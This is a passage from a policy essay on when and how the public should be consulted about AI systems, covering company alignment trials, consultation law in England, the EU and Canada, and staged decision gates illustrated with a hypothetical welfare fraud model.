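Some proposals could not have passed. For example, the researchers removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity because a change to the constitution could not make the model do so. They would presumably also have removed a demand that Anthropic delay the model. The researchers also screened out people who had not recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. But a model can affect people who have never heard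 of it, such as welfare applicants whose caseworker uses it to summarise their files.

The trial probably had some influence on a product. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that Anthropic added a principle to Claude 3's constitution encouraging respect for disability rights, one of the subjects on which the public had gone further than the company. It is hard to tell how much difference the principle made. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) points out that Anthropic combined several training methods, which obscured the influence of each. Anthropic published a new constitution in 2026, but nothing published indicates that a public vote of this kind informed it.

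### Values for particular situations

Agreement on a broad rule may do little to settle how an AI should behave. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) criticizes the 2023 process for producing statements such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people can vote for the second statement and still want the AI to give opposite answers to a question about abortion.

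Their alternative begins with specific situations, presented as three deliberately divisive questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about what mattered in a good reply and summarised their views on "values cards". One participant might want the reply to help the girl make her own choice, while another might want it to help her find people with more life experience.

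Participants then saw pairs of cards and judged which was wiser for that situation. Each judgement became a link from one card to another, and the links formed a "moral graph", in which the cards people judged wisest ranked highest. These cards often came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, although nobody had defined them as experts beforehand.

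Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. These figures are high for such a divisive subject. But the experiments on voice found that people often rate a process as fairer once they have had a chance to speak, and these participants had not yet lost anything. Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph, so nobody knows whether the participants would have liked the answers such a model gave.

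Asking people about concrete cases partly makes up for a general-purpose model's lack of a specific context, because people can reason about a frightened girl more easily than about an abstract value like "respect". But someone still has to choose the cases, and the researchers chose only three here, while a chatbot's users will raise many others.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec itself.

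OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. This figure probably counts pairs of answers placed in the same order, in which case a random ranking would score 50%. OpenAI concedes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Spec, so the 80% figure may overstate the public's agreement with the Spec itself.

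Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an automated system each looked for patterns in them and drafted changes to the Spec. Only the researcher noticed that participants wanted the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to accept. Summaries in LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) and OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) give the same outcomes.

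| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is acceptable, whatever the topic | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused | Campaigns could target individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI wanted more research and safeguards |

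OpenAI accepted the public's preference on the wording of an existing rule, but rejected or postponed the two proposals that would have allowed something new. OpenAI's help page *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibits individualised campaign messages even if a person checks them before they are sent.

OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. A participant may like a persuasive message on her own screen without considering a campaign that sends a different one to each of a million voters. The driverless-car surveys found a similar gap between what people want as consumers and as citizens. But OpenAI could have explained the risk to participants and asked them again. It neither asked them to weigh such trade-offs nor checked its final proposals with them.

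In its 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback. Any employee can propose a change, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders", apparently OpenAI staff, approves the final text.

Meta's Community Alignment Dataset, a larger collection of public preferences, drew on 15,000 people in five countries, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). A larger sample can cover more kinds of people, but *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) observes that people who supply such data have no authority over the final model.

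### Decisions outside the trials

| Decision | The public's part in the three trials |
|---|---|
| Whether to build the model, and how soon | None |
| Which data to use in pre-training | None |
| How the model should answer | Votes, interviews and rankings |
| Which public proposals to put into practice | None; researchers or company staff decided |
| Which customers can have the model | None |

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover a company's organisational and governance decisions and could distract attention from them. Their participants read that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but they contributed to only one decision, about the chatbot's rules.

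The Model Spec also assumes that OpenAI will keep releasing models. Its first stated goal is to keep deploying them in stages, and it usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects to achieve within three months. Someone who thinks the company should wait two years before releasing a stronger model could not express that view by ranking four answers. OpenAI also warned in 2025 that public input was less likely to change the Spec's highest-level rules than its lower-level ones.

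The public has opinions on these larger questions. In polls, most US adults say AI is developing too fast. Their answers don't show what they would give up for slower development, such as cheaper software or earlier medical advances. But an organisation that wanted to involve the public in setting goals would at least have to ask people about questions like this.

One can reasonably argue that elected governments, rather than a thousand survey participants, should decide how fast an industry moves, but that is a poor reason to leave the decision to the companies.

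### What company staff said about context

Even staff who want to involve the public can find it hard to know what to ask. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), from the British research organisation the Ada Lovelace Institute, draws on interviews with nine people at commercial AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Employees on product teams found public input easier to obtain because participants could picture the product and its effects. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the company did not think it had a useful impact.

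Groves and colleagues conclude that successful participation requires a clear use case, which a general-purpose model lacks. This is a serious obstacle to consulting people before a model is built, but a weaker reason not to ask about its pace of development, cost or training data, since people can have views on these without knowing every future use. One interviewee made this point about people who posted pictures online in 2007, not knowing that a company would train a model on the pictures years later: "So the public should have a say."

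Interviewees also described problems beyond lack of context. They said that participation was expensive, that nobody was clearly responsible for it, and that companies did not reward it. One recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. A company that does this would waste people's time whether its product was general-purpose or had only one use.

Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations, so the 12 people who accepted may not be typical. Most were already interested in participation or ethics, and all worked in North America or Europe. Their interviews led to the finding that companies did little of this work, which describes 2022, before the three trials. Two of those trials used specific requests to supply some of the missing context, but it is still difficult to ask people about a product with no fixed use.

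### Participation at the level of the application

*Participation in the age of foundation models*, by Harini Suresh, Emily Tseng and colleagues, proposes moving most participation closer to where people use a model. They argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits what the public can achieve at the level of the base model, because companies have little incentive to share control and a model for everyone requires rules so general that local knowledge hardly counts. For example, a teacher can judge an AI tutor for her own classroom much better than she can say whether respect matters more than clear intentions in every conversation.

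The proposal by Suresh and colleagues has three layers, named after the parts of a floor. The foundation is the base model. The subfloor consists of data, tests and rules that organisations in one field share. The surface is a particular tool in a particular place.

They illustrate this with software that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes. At the subfloor, patient groups could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to adapt a speech model, and test it for known dangers, such as errors that affect Black mothers. Sharing this work would spare each clinic from repeating the same tests with too little data. At the surface, the patients and staff of a single clinic could decide whether to use the software and how a patient could opt out.

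The arrangement would restore something like the goal-setting stage. People would consider a specific use of a general-purpose model, without having to guess what the model might do to humanity. If the hypothetical welfare office considered using one to read applications, applicants could still ask for a different project. Welfare charities from several cities could keep a shared set of test cases, including honest mistakes that a model might take for fraud.

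By then, however, someone else has already designed the base model. Suresh and colleagues accept that an adapted model inherits the base model's limitations, including its biases. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, gives an example in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). If a base model refuses to produce political criticism, products built on it may refuse too, and their users may not realise why. A panel at a newspaper or a city office could reject such a model, but if every affordable model had the same fault, the panel would have to accept a flawed tool or go without.

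Local participation also leaves out some people. Many users talk to a chatbot directly, with no clinic or welfare office to organise a meeting. Other people object to how the company trained the model. For example, a patients' panel does not help a writer whose articles the company used as training data.

As a partial solution for writers, Suresh and colleagues suggest that a journalists' union could bargain with an AI company for payment on behalf of thousands of journalists who could not afford to sue individually. Suresh and colleagues also want the developers of base models to respond to demands from the layers built on those models. Their examples are hypothetical, and a company with plenty of other customers could ignore such demands. A union or a group of large buyers would have more influence than a panel at a single clinic because it could withhold something the company wants.

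Whether a model's application is the right place to involve the public depends on where the harm comes from. A meeting before a city chooses its goal is early enough to address the risk that the city will use a model to look for the wrong thing. Even as the first step in the city's project, however, that meeting is late for addressing bias from pre-training, because the company that developed the model has already made its main decisions.

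Companies often replace their models, so a complaint that comes too late to change one version may still affect the next. A city that tests a model with its applicants could send the results to the developer and make its next contract depend on the developer's reply. This would give applicants some influence over future models, but not over whether the company builds them.

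## Legal rules on when people must be consulted

Most of the organisations described so far could choose whether and when to consult people. Where the law requires consultation, someone has to decide how early it must happen. Courts and treaty bodies were working on this question long before it arose for AI systems, mostly in disputes over schools, care homes and industrial sites.

### The formative stage in English law

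In 1985 a judge quashed a decision by the London borough of Brent to close two schools, because the council had not consulted properly, particularly with parents. The judge accepted four requirements for a fair consultation, which lawyers call the Gunning principles after the name of the case:

1. The authority consults while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It gives enough reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently and respond.
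3. It gives them adequate time.
4. It conscientiously takes their responses into account when it decides.

Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014), a barristers' note on a later case, defines "formative stage" as a point early enough to influence the outcome. The test therefore depends on how settled the decision is rather than on the date. The barrister Mathew Purchase says an authority can usually consult on a single preferred option, but must be willing to change its mind.

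An authority must consult before it has made up its mind, but it can also consult too soon. In 2025 head teachers challenged the way Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, had consulted on a new inspection framework. The judge, quoted in *Consultation* (Goudie, 2025), said that in practice there must be a specific proposal, because otherwise people's responses have no focus. A meeting that asked residents what the welfare office should do about overpayments, before officials had any plan, might therefore not legally count as consultation.

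The UK Supreme Court approved the four principles in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). Central government had cut the money it gave councils for council tax relief, a discount for poorer households. Haringey, a borough in north London, proposed to cover the gap by reducing the discount for working-age claimants by 18% to 22%. According to the court's summary, the council presented the reduction as a result of the funding cut and asked only how to share it among claimants. The council could instead have raised council tax, cut other services or spent its reserves. Only about 20 of the 1,287 responses mentioned any such alternative.

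All five judges found the consultation unlawful. Haringey had consulted people before it adopted the scheme, but it had hidden the main choice from them. If the same rule applied to the welfare office, officials could not ask applicants to rank three cut-off scores while implying that the city had no alternative to a model. They would have to mention the realistic alternatives, such as random checks or a shorter form, and explain briefly why they preferred the model. Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC* includes extracts in which one judge, Lord Wilson, suggested that authorities might have to be more specific with the public, particularly poorer people, than with other public bodies.

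### Who has a right to be consulted

The welfare office might not have to consult anyone. Lord Reed, another judge in *Moseley*, wrote that English common law imposes no general duty to consult people before adopting a measure that may affect them. A duty to consult usually comes from a statute, a promise, an established practice, or an interest strong enough for people to expect a hearing.

A case from July 2026 shows how strong that interest may need to be. The London borough of Bromley decided to close an adult education centre without consulting the 99 people with learning difficulties and disabilities who regularly used it. Local Government Lawyer's *Lack of consultation sees Court of Appeal quash decision by council* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal found the council had a duty to consult them and their carers. The users were a small, easily identified group, and for some of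 them the centre was the main part of life outside the home.

Welfare applicants are harder to fit into this category because the city doesn't know who will apply next year. English judges have also said that an authority must do somewhat more to be fair when it takes away an existing benefit than when someone applies for a future one. People who already depend on the office for their rent would therefore have a better claim to be consulted than first-time applicants, even though the model would score the new applicants.

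Asking for views early does not always create legal obligations either. In 2025 the Court of Appeal considered the Home Office's discussions with policing bodies about proposed regulations. Local Government Lawyer's *Public Law Case Update Q2 2025* says the court treated these as ordinary policymaking rather than formal consultation. According to Inner Temple Library's *Seeking views on “sufficiently crystallised” proposals will not always engage Gunning requirements* (2025), an authority that voluntarily asks interested parties about a proposal at the formative stage does not necessarily have to meet the Gunning standards. A welfare director could therefore ask a few friendly charities for their views without having to consult everyone else.

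### What a court can order

A court can quash an authority's decision if the authority consulted too late or not at all. In the Bromley case, the council must consult the centre's users in line with the Gunning principles before it decides again, and the centre stays open in the meantime. The court did not forbid the closure, so the council may still reach the same decision after consulting.

A legal challenge, like a consultation, can come too late. In *Moseley* the claimants got less than in Bromley, where the council had yet to develop the site. The Supreme Court declared Haringey's consultation unlawful but refused to order a new one, which it considered disproportionate. By then, 21 months had passed since Haringey adopted its scheme.

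English courts must also refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would have been substantially the same without the unlawful conduct. Solicitors Journal's *R (BUJ) v London Borough of Bromley* explains that the first judge refused a remedy on this ground. The Court of Appeal thought it possible, perhaps probable, but not highly likely that the council would decide the same way again. The council might, for instance, have kept some classes on the site alongside new housing. Gowling WLG's *Public law case update Q4 2025* says that an authority will usually fail this test if the court can't tell what it would have done had it acted lawfully.

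Claimants normally have three months to bring a case. Bromley told none of the centre's users about its decision in that time, and the court let the claim proceed. This could matter a great deal for AI, since people often learn about a system long after its launch, as they did with predictive policing in Pittsburgh.

### When all options are open

The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental decisions adopted in Denmark in 1998, guarantees rights to information, participation and access to justice (FCDO, 2005). Article 6(4) requires countries to provide for early public participation, when all options are open and participation can be effective. The EU and all its member states are parties to the convention. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1367/2006* (2006) similarly requires EU institutions to let the public take part in environmental plans "when all options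 are still open".

On paper, this is stricter than the Gunning principles, which allow an authority to start with a preferred option. UNECE's official guidance on the convention, the *Maastricht Recommendations on Promoting Effective Public Participation in Decision-making in Environmental Matters* (2014), includes the "zero option" of not going ahead among the options that should be open. For the welfare office, the zero option would mean having no model.

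In a case about a Lithuanian landfill, the convention's Compliance Committee, which examines complaints, accepted that a decision can proceed in tiers. Once the public has helped to choose among the options at one stage, the next stage need only deal with what remains, although the rule taken literally would require every hearing to start from nothing. In a case about a power station in Albania, however, the authorities had chosen the site without the public, and the committee found that involving people in later decisions could not make up for this. A digest of the committee's findings by EEB (2026), a federation of environmental groups, has separate headings for multiple decisions and for participation after construction has begun.

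The committee can find that a country has broken the convention, but only national courts can cancel a permit. The convention also covers only environmental matters, so it might give residents a say over a data centre but not over a welfare model that runs there.

### Free, prior and informed consent

The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) goes further than consultation. Before a state adopts a measure that may affect Indigenous peoples, it should consult them through their own representative institutions to obtain their free, prior and informed consent. "Free" means without coercion, "informed" means that people know what they are agreeing to, and "prior" means before the state adopts the measure or approves the project. A request for consent to a system that the state has already bought would therefore normally come too late.

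The declaration is not a treaty, although some countries have written parts of it into law. Governments disagree about whether a people can stop a measure by withholding consent or whether the state only has to try in good faith to obtain it.

Consent in this sense belongs to a people, so signatures from individuals are not enough. *AI and Digital Technologies*, from New Zealand's Te Kāhui Tika Tangata Human Rights Commission, also treats human rights as both individual and collective, and notes that AI affects communities through data, culture and decision-making. The developers of the Māori voice model approached the speaker's tribes only after building it, so the discussions could settle who would look after the model but not whether to build it.

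### Assessments before data use and deployment

Laws on data and AI mostly rely on impact assessments, in which an organisation writes down the risks of a system and what it will do about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires one before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people. Under Article 35(9), the organisation must seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives, "where appropriate", though it may also protect commercial and public interests. Consultation is therefore not always required, but an organisation that consults nobody should be able to explain why.

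This duty can arise before deployment, since training a model on personal records is itself a use of personal data. If the city trained a model on its old investigation files, it would need to complete the assessment first. If it bought a finished model, the duty might arise only when staff first ran applicants' records through it. Applicants cannot veto the project in either case. But if the assessment shows a high risk that the city cannot reduce, the city must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the processing.

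The EU's AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones, to complete before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The welfare model would probably be one, because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. The city would have to describe who might be affected, what harm they could suffer and how they could complain. Article 27 does not oblige it to speak to any of them, and the Act's preamble says only that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups. The city would have to notify a regulator of the results but would not need permission to proceed.

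Article 27 does not yet apply. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to delay the duties for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A city that started using an existing product in early 2027 might therefore score applicants with it for more than three years before Article 27 required an assessment. The amendments did not change Article 35 of the GDPR.

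Even when it applies in full, the Act will have little effect on goal-setting. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not cover research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, so a city's assessment starts from a purpose that someone else may have chosen.

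The Act forbids some purposes outright, without requiring developers to consult anybody. Since 2 December 2026, its bans have covered systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, this ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability. It applies when they release a system that is intended to generate such material or lacks adequate safeguards.

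Canada has required assessments of federal systems since 2020. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results "prior to the production" of a system, meaning before it handles real cases. Departments must update the assessment if the system's function or scope changes. Official advice is to complete it at the start of design and again before launch. The start of design would be a better time to hear from people.

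The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It asks whom the department has consulted, but a department can complete it without consulting anyone outside government. The answers produce an impact level, which determines the safeguards. Senior officials can refuse to approve a system, but the people it affects cannot. The directive would not bind a Canadian city.

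### Consulting after purchase but before launch

Suppose the welfare office signs a five-year contract for a finished model, then holds a two-month consultation before switching it on. In the table, each rule is assumed to apply to the city, although several would not.

| Rule | When the duty arises | Must the city hear affected people? | Who could refuse the goal? | Would this consultation be in time? |
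|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunning principles | While the proposal is formative | Only if something else creates a duty to consult | The city, after considering responses | Not on whether to buy; yes on choices still open |
| Aarhus, Article 6(4) | When all options are open | Yes | The city | No, unless the public had a say before the purchase |
| Free, prior and informed consent | Before the state adopts the measure | Yes, through their own institutions | The people themselves, though governments dispute this | No |
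| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Before high-risk use of personal data | Where appropriate | The city or the data protection authority | Yes, if no applicant's data has gone through the model |
| AI Act, Article 27 (from December 2027) | Before first use | No | The city | Yes |
| Canadian directive | Before production | No | Senior officials | Yes |

The rules written for data and AI would accept a consultation held in the weeks before launch, which the older rules would mostly reject. The newer rules were designed to catch risks before a system affects anyone, and consulting people at that point may be early enough for that purpose. But by then applicants could improve only the details of the search for overpayments.

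The result under the Gunning principles could be different if the city had signed up for a one-month trial that it could leave at no charge, and officials were willing to leave. The decision to adopt the model might then still be at a formative stage.

### A British proposal for earlier checks

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made a similar complaint about timing in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026). It said that the laws that could cover AI apply mainly at deployment, which leaves responsibility with a system's users rather than its designers. Regulators cannot test systems before release or block dangerous ones. According to Computer Weekly, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator are among those with no power to refuse or pre-approve new AI products.

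The committee wants a law that imposes duties at every stage, from design onwards. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them, as Rijo (2026) explains in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The official check would happen earlier, but the approval would come from a regulator, and the published recommendations do not give affected people a role in each project.

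The committee suggested banning subliminal techniques and some uses of profiling and biometric data, with a public consultation to decide the final list. People could then reject a goal before any organisation adopted it, so the consultation would serve as early participation for every later project. It would not help residents who object to a lawful goal in their own city.

None of this is law. The government's reply was due by 14 November. On 1 December, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained that the reply had not appeared.

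### The case against stricter duties

A stricter duty could discourage the early conversations it is meant to protect. If every informal chat about an idea had to meet the Gunning standards, officials might talk to nobody until their lawyers had approved a document, when the idea would be harder to change. The 2025 ruling on the Home Office lets officials seek views informally and choose whom to ask, so it protects candid conversation with insiders better than it protects applicants.

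Delay can hurt the people a consultation is supposed to help. If the city planned to search for unpaid entitlements, each month of meetings would cost some families a month of payments. The AI Act also shows that legislators can impose duties faster than anyone can carry them out. The EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules partly because of "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". But according to the amending law, the causes were late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, so the postponement is weak evidence against a duty to consult people.

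Consulting people often costs little compared with the project itself. Bromley had appraised nine options and allocated £27.3 million for housing on the site. Talking to 99 learners and their carers would have cost much less than that, and probably less than the lawsuit. Consulting 20,000 applicants would cost more, but a city could consult a panel and advice charities instead.

The risk that these procedures become a formality is harder to dismiss. Haringey published a document, distributed a questionnaire and collected more than a thousand responses, but didn't consult anyone on the main choice. A department can likewise answer 106 questions without changing its plans. An earlier deadline would not prevent this. The requirement in *Moseley* to mention realistic alternatives helps more, because people learn what they could ask for, but a court can't make officials open-minded.

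A legislature could limit the duty to consult to systems that may cause people to lose their income, home or children. It could require consultation just before a public body publishes its request to suppliers. At that point the body would have a specific proposal for people to discuss, as the English courts expect, but no contract. If it consulted nobody, applicants could ask a court to stop the purchase while stopping it would still cost little. This rule would not cover tools that cities acquire without a formal request. For those tools, the latest workable trigger for the duty would be their first use on a real case.

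## Evaluating a project in stages from the start

A law can usually require consultation at only one moment, such as the day a city publishes its request to suppliers. Staged evaluation spreads checks over the whole life of a project, and at each check somebody has the authority to stop the project. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, recall that Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud-detection system called MiDAS for over two years before realising that more than 90% of its flags were false. The system affected hundreds of thousands of people in that time. With an error rate that high, checking fifty flags by hand before launch would have exposed the problem.

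### Six decision gates

Before a project reaches a decision gate, the organisation should write down the question to be decided, the evidence it needs, who it will hear from, who decides and what result would stop the project. The welfare office's list might look like this.

| Gate | Question | Evidence | Who is heard | Who decides | What stops the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Is this the right problem, and is a model the best response? | A hand check of 400 random applications; the cost of a shorter form or more caseworkers | Applicants, advice charities, caseworkers | A council committee | A better form would prevent at least half of overpayments |
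| Design | Does the target variable measure what the office cares about? | 200 old files that two caseworkers read separately | Applicants, caseworkers, a statistician | The committee | The two disagree on more than a fifth of the files |
| Test | Does the model beat the present method without burdening one group? | Results on randomly checked applications | Applicants, on the cut-off and the groups to compare | An official from outside the welfare office | It finds fewer than 400 overpayments a year, or needless flags differ between groups by more than 3 percentage points |
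| Pilot | Does it still do so on real cases? | Three months in one district | Applicants whom the model flagged; caseworkers | The same official | The same limits, or a wrong flag that costs a family its rent money |
| Deployment | Can staff run the model, and can they manage without it? | A trial of the appeal route and a week with the model off | Applicants and caseworkers | The committee | No working appeal route, or no right to suspend the contract |
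| Review | Is the model still worth having? | A year of errors, complaints and random checks | A new panel of applicants | The panel can suspend; the committee can renew | A broken limit, or no renewal within twelve months |

The goal gate comes before the city approaches suppliers. *Gear Shift* (Young, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a primer on government technology, also argues that public input matters most before procurement begins. The welfare director gives evidence at every gate but cannot approve the project at any of them, because the director has the most to lose if it stops. A project that fails at one gate can return to an earlier one, as when a model with a poor target variable goes back to design.

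### The welfare model fails its pilot

Suppose the hand check finds 20 overpayments in 400 applications, and nine of them come from one confusing question on the form. Rewording the question would prevent 45% of overpayments. That is just under the 50% limit, so the committee lets the project continue, but it also tells the office to fix the form. At the design gate, the two caseworkers agree on 170 of the 200 files, or 85%, so the project passes again.

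Applicants at the goal meeting had warned that questions about income are often mistranslated. The team therefore compares the 4,000 people a year who apply with an interpreter to the 16,000 who apply without one. For each group, it calculates the rate of needless flags, which is the share of all applicants whom the model flags and investigators then clear. The city can calculate this rate without having to investigate applicants the model did not flag.

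Investigators using their own judgement find 400 overpayments a year. The team tests three cut-offs and scales the results up to a full year.

| Cut-off | Applications flagged | Overpayments found | Needless flags without an interpreter | Needless flags with an interpreter | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,000 | 600 | 1,000 (6.25%) | 400 (10%) | 3.75 points | Fails on the gap |
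| Middle | 1,000 | 450 | 400 (2.5%) | 150 (3.75%) | 1.25 points | Passes |
| High | 500 | 250 | 190 (1.2%) | 60 (1.5%) | 0.3 points | Fails on overpayments found |

The pilot uses the middle cut-off. In three months the district office receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them through an interpreter. The model finds 24 overpayments, more than the 20 required for a pilot of this size. But it needlessly flags 16 of the 200 people with an interpreter (8%) and 24 of the 800 without one (3%). The project stops because of this 5-point gap.

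Some of that gap could be due to chance, because the pilot was small. If the true gap were 1.25 points, as in testing, a pilot of this size would show a gap of more than 3 points about one time in ten. If the true gap were 5 points, the model would pass about one time in six. A pilot four times as large would halve the random error, but it would also expose four times as many applicants to a model that might be unfair. The city could decide in advance to run a longer pilot after a narrow failure and to send the project back to design after a wide one.

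### Why the limits come before the results

Once the results are in, the director can find reasons to continue, arguing that sixteen people is a small number or that a limit of 6 points might also have been reasonable. The director could also switch to another measure, the share of each group's flags that were needless. If ten of the 24 overpayments came from people with an interpreter, that share would be 62% for their group (16 of 26) and 63% for the other (24 of 38), so by this measure the model would treat the two groups almost identically. The director could honestly prefer this measure, since Amsterdam's figures also supported different conclusions depending on the measure used.

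If the city chooses the measure and the limit before the pilot, the director has to argue openly for changing them later. Applicants benefit too, because they can discuss how large a gap between groups is tolerable before anyone knows which group it will harm. By the end of the pilot, the people it harmed are a small minority who must persuade everyone else to give up a working system.

One weakness of early limits, which follows from Collingridge's dilemma, is that people set them when they know least. For example, nobody may have thought of interpreters until the pilot began. The city should therefore be free to add or tighten limits at any time. To relax one, it should have to explain its reasons publicly and run a new pilot, so that it does not choose the new limit to fit results it has already seen.

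### What drug trials do differently

Drug developers already use gates of this kind. In phase 1, researchers give a drug to a few dozen people to look for dangerous side effects and a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they usually assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to either the new drug or a comparison, such as an existing treatment or a placebo. Regulators then decide whether to approve the drug, and monitoring continues after it goes on sale. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

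Researchers running a large trial name its main outcome and plan the analysis before they see the results, because repeated checking can make a useless drug look effective. If they test the data five times as it comes in and stop at the first result that passes the usual 5% threshold, they will wrongly declare such a drug a success about 14% of the time. Many large trials therefore have an independent committee that reviews interim results under stricter rules. It can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is doing harm, is unlikely to work, or clearly works.

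The last reason also matters for AI. In the 1986 trial of AZT, the first effective drug against AIDS, 19 patients on the placebo died, compared with one on the drug. The trial ended early, and doctors offered AZT to the patients who had been taking the placebo. A city could likewise plan to shorten a pilot if a model finds many families who are owed money and does little harm.

However, drug trials are a poor guide to the first gate. A trial starts with a drug, so patients who would rather have better housing or shorter waiting times cannot make that the subject of the trial. Patients can also refuse to join, whereas a welfare applicant in the pilot district may have no other way to claim benefits. And an approved drug keeps the same formula, while a city may retrain its model every month. The model should therefore go back to the test gate after each major change.

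Patients have gained some influence over the later stages. AIDS patients pressed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider their experience, and its Patient Representative Program now recruits and trains patients to advise on matters such as trial design, the outcomes a trial measures, and the balance of risks and benefits. Anna Lenhart's *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a similar program for people subject to AI decisions about housing, jobs or bail. Under the proposal, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's buying, would try including such representatives in procurement, and NIST, the national standards agency, would try including them in its work on standards.

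Few people arrive at public meetings ready to discuss error rates, and trained representatives could help with this. In the welfare project, they could help choose the 3-point limit and the groups to compare. But training and regular contact with officials may make representatives less like the people they speak for. Lenhart acknowledges that the FDA's programme has struggled with participation that is inaccessible or exploitative. Representatives who join at procurement may also find that the agency has already decided to buy an AI system.

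### Proposals for asking whether to build

A second memo, *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch, starts at an earlier stage. Ozer and Hirsch argue that too many US state leaders accept claims about AI's benefits and go straight to deciding how to use it. They want every state to have a consistent process that first considers whether to use AI at all, but would let each state choose its own arrangements.

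Kawakami and colleagues worked out in more detail what an agency might discuss at that point. Between November 2022 and June 2023, they held sessions with 32 people from four US public agencies and three community advocacy groups: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and eleven advocates. Participants suggested questions that agencies should settle before developing a tool, then commented on one another's suggestions. The resulting guidebook has 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on society and law, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on running the tool after it is developed.

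For one question, staff imagine that the tool does its job perfectly and list the problems this might create elsewhere. A participant's story shows why this is useful. Leaders at one agency had asked for a model that would find fraud where nobody suspected any. The developers tried to talk them out of it because it would have produced many false alarms and more referrals than investigators could handle. Even a perfectly accurate welfare model would find about 1,000 overpayments a year, compared with the 400 investigators find now, and the office might not have enough staff to handle the extra repayments and appeals.

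The guidebook suggests four steps. A facilitator chooses topics and participants. The participants discuss some of the questions in a workshop. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the main counter-arguments and any work still to do. Finally, the agency publishes the report, holds public meetings and lets people comment anonymously online. Some frontline workers said they would rather meet separately first and bring their concerns to the larger group in writing, since speaking up in front of managers can be daunting.

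Although community advocates helped write the questions, Kawakami and colleagues designed this version for discussions among agency staff. In the suggested procedure, residents comment mainly on a recommendation that staff have already drafted. An agency could correct this by holding the public meetings before the workshop. The guidebook also leaves the final decision to the agency's own procedures. Kawakami and colleagues had planned to require consensus at the workshop, but participants thought this impractical and unnecessary. An agency therefore still has to name who decides and specify what result would stop the project.

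The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society organisation, offers similar guidance for companies as well as governments. Its *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), produced with SocietyInside, draws on consultation with more than 300 people and groups. It advises developers to check whether anyone needs a system before designing it, and to tell participants in advance which decisions they cannot change. It also recommends a public log of product changes, which the welfare office could use to show applicants that their warning about interpreters had led to a new test.

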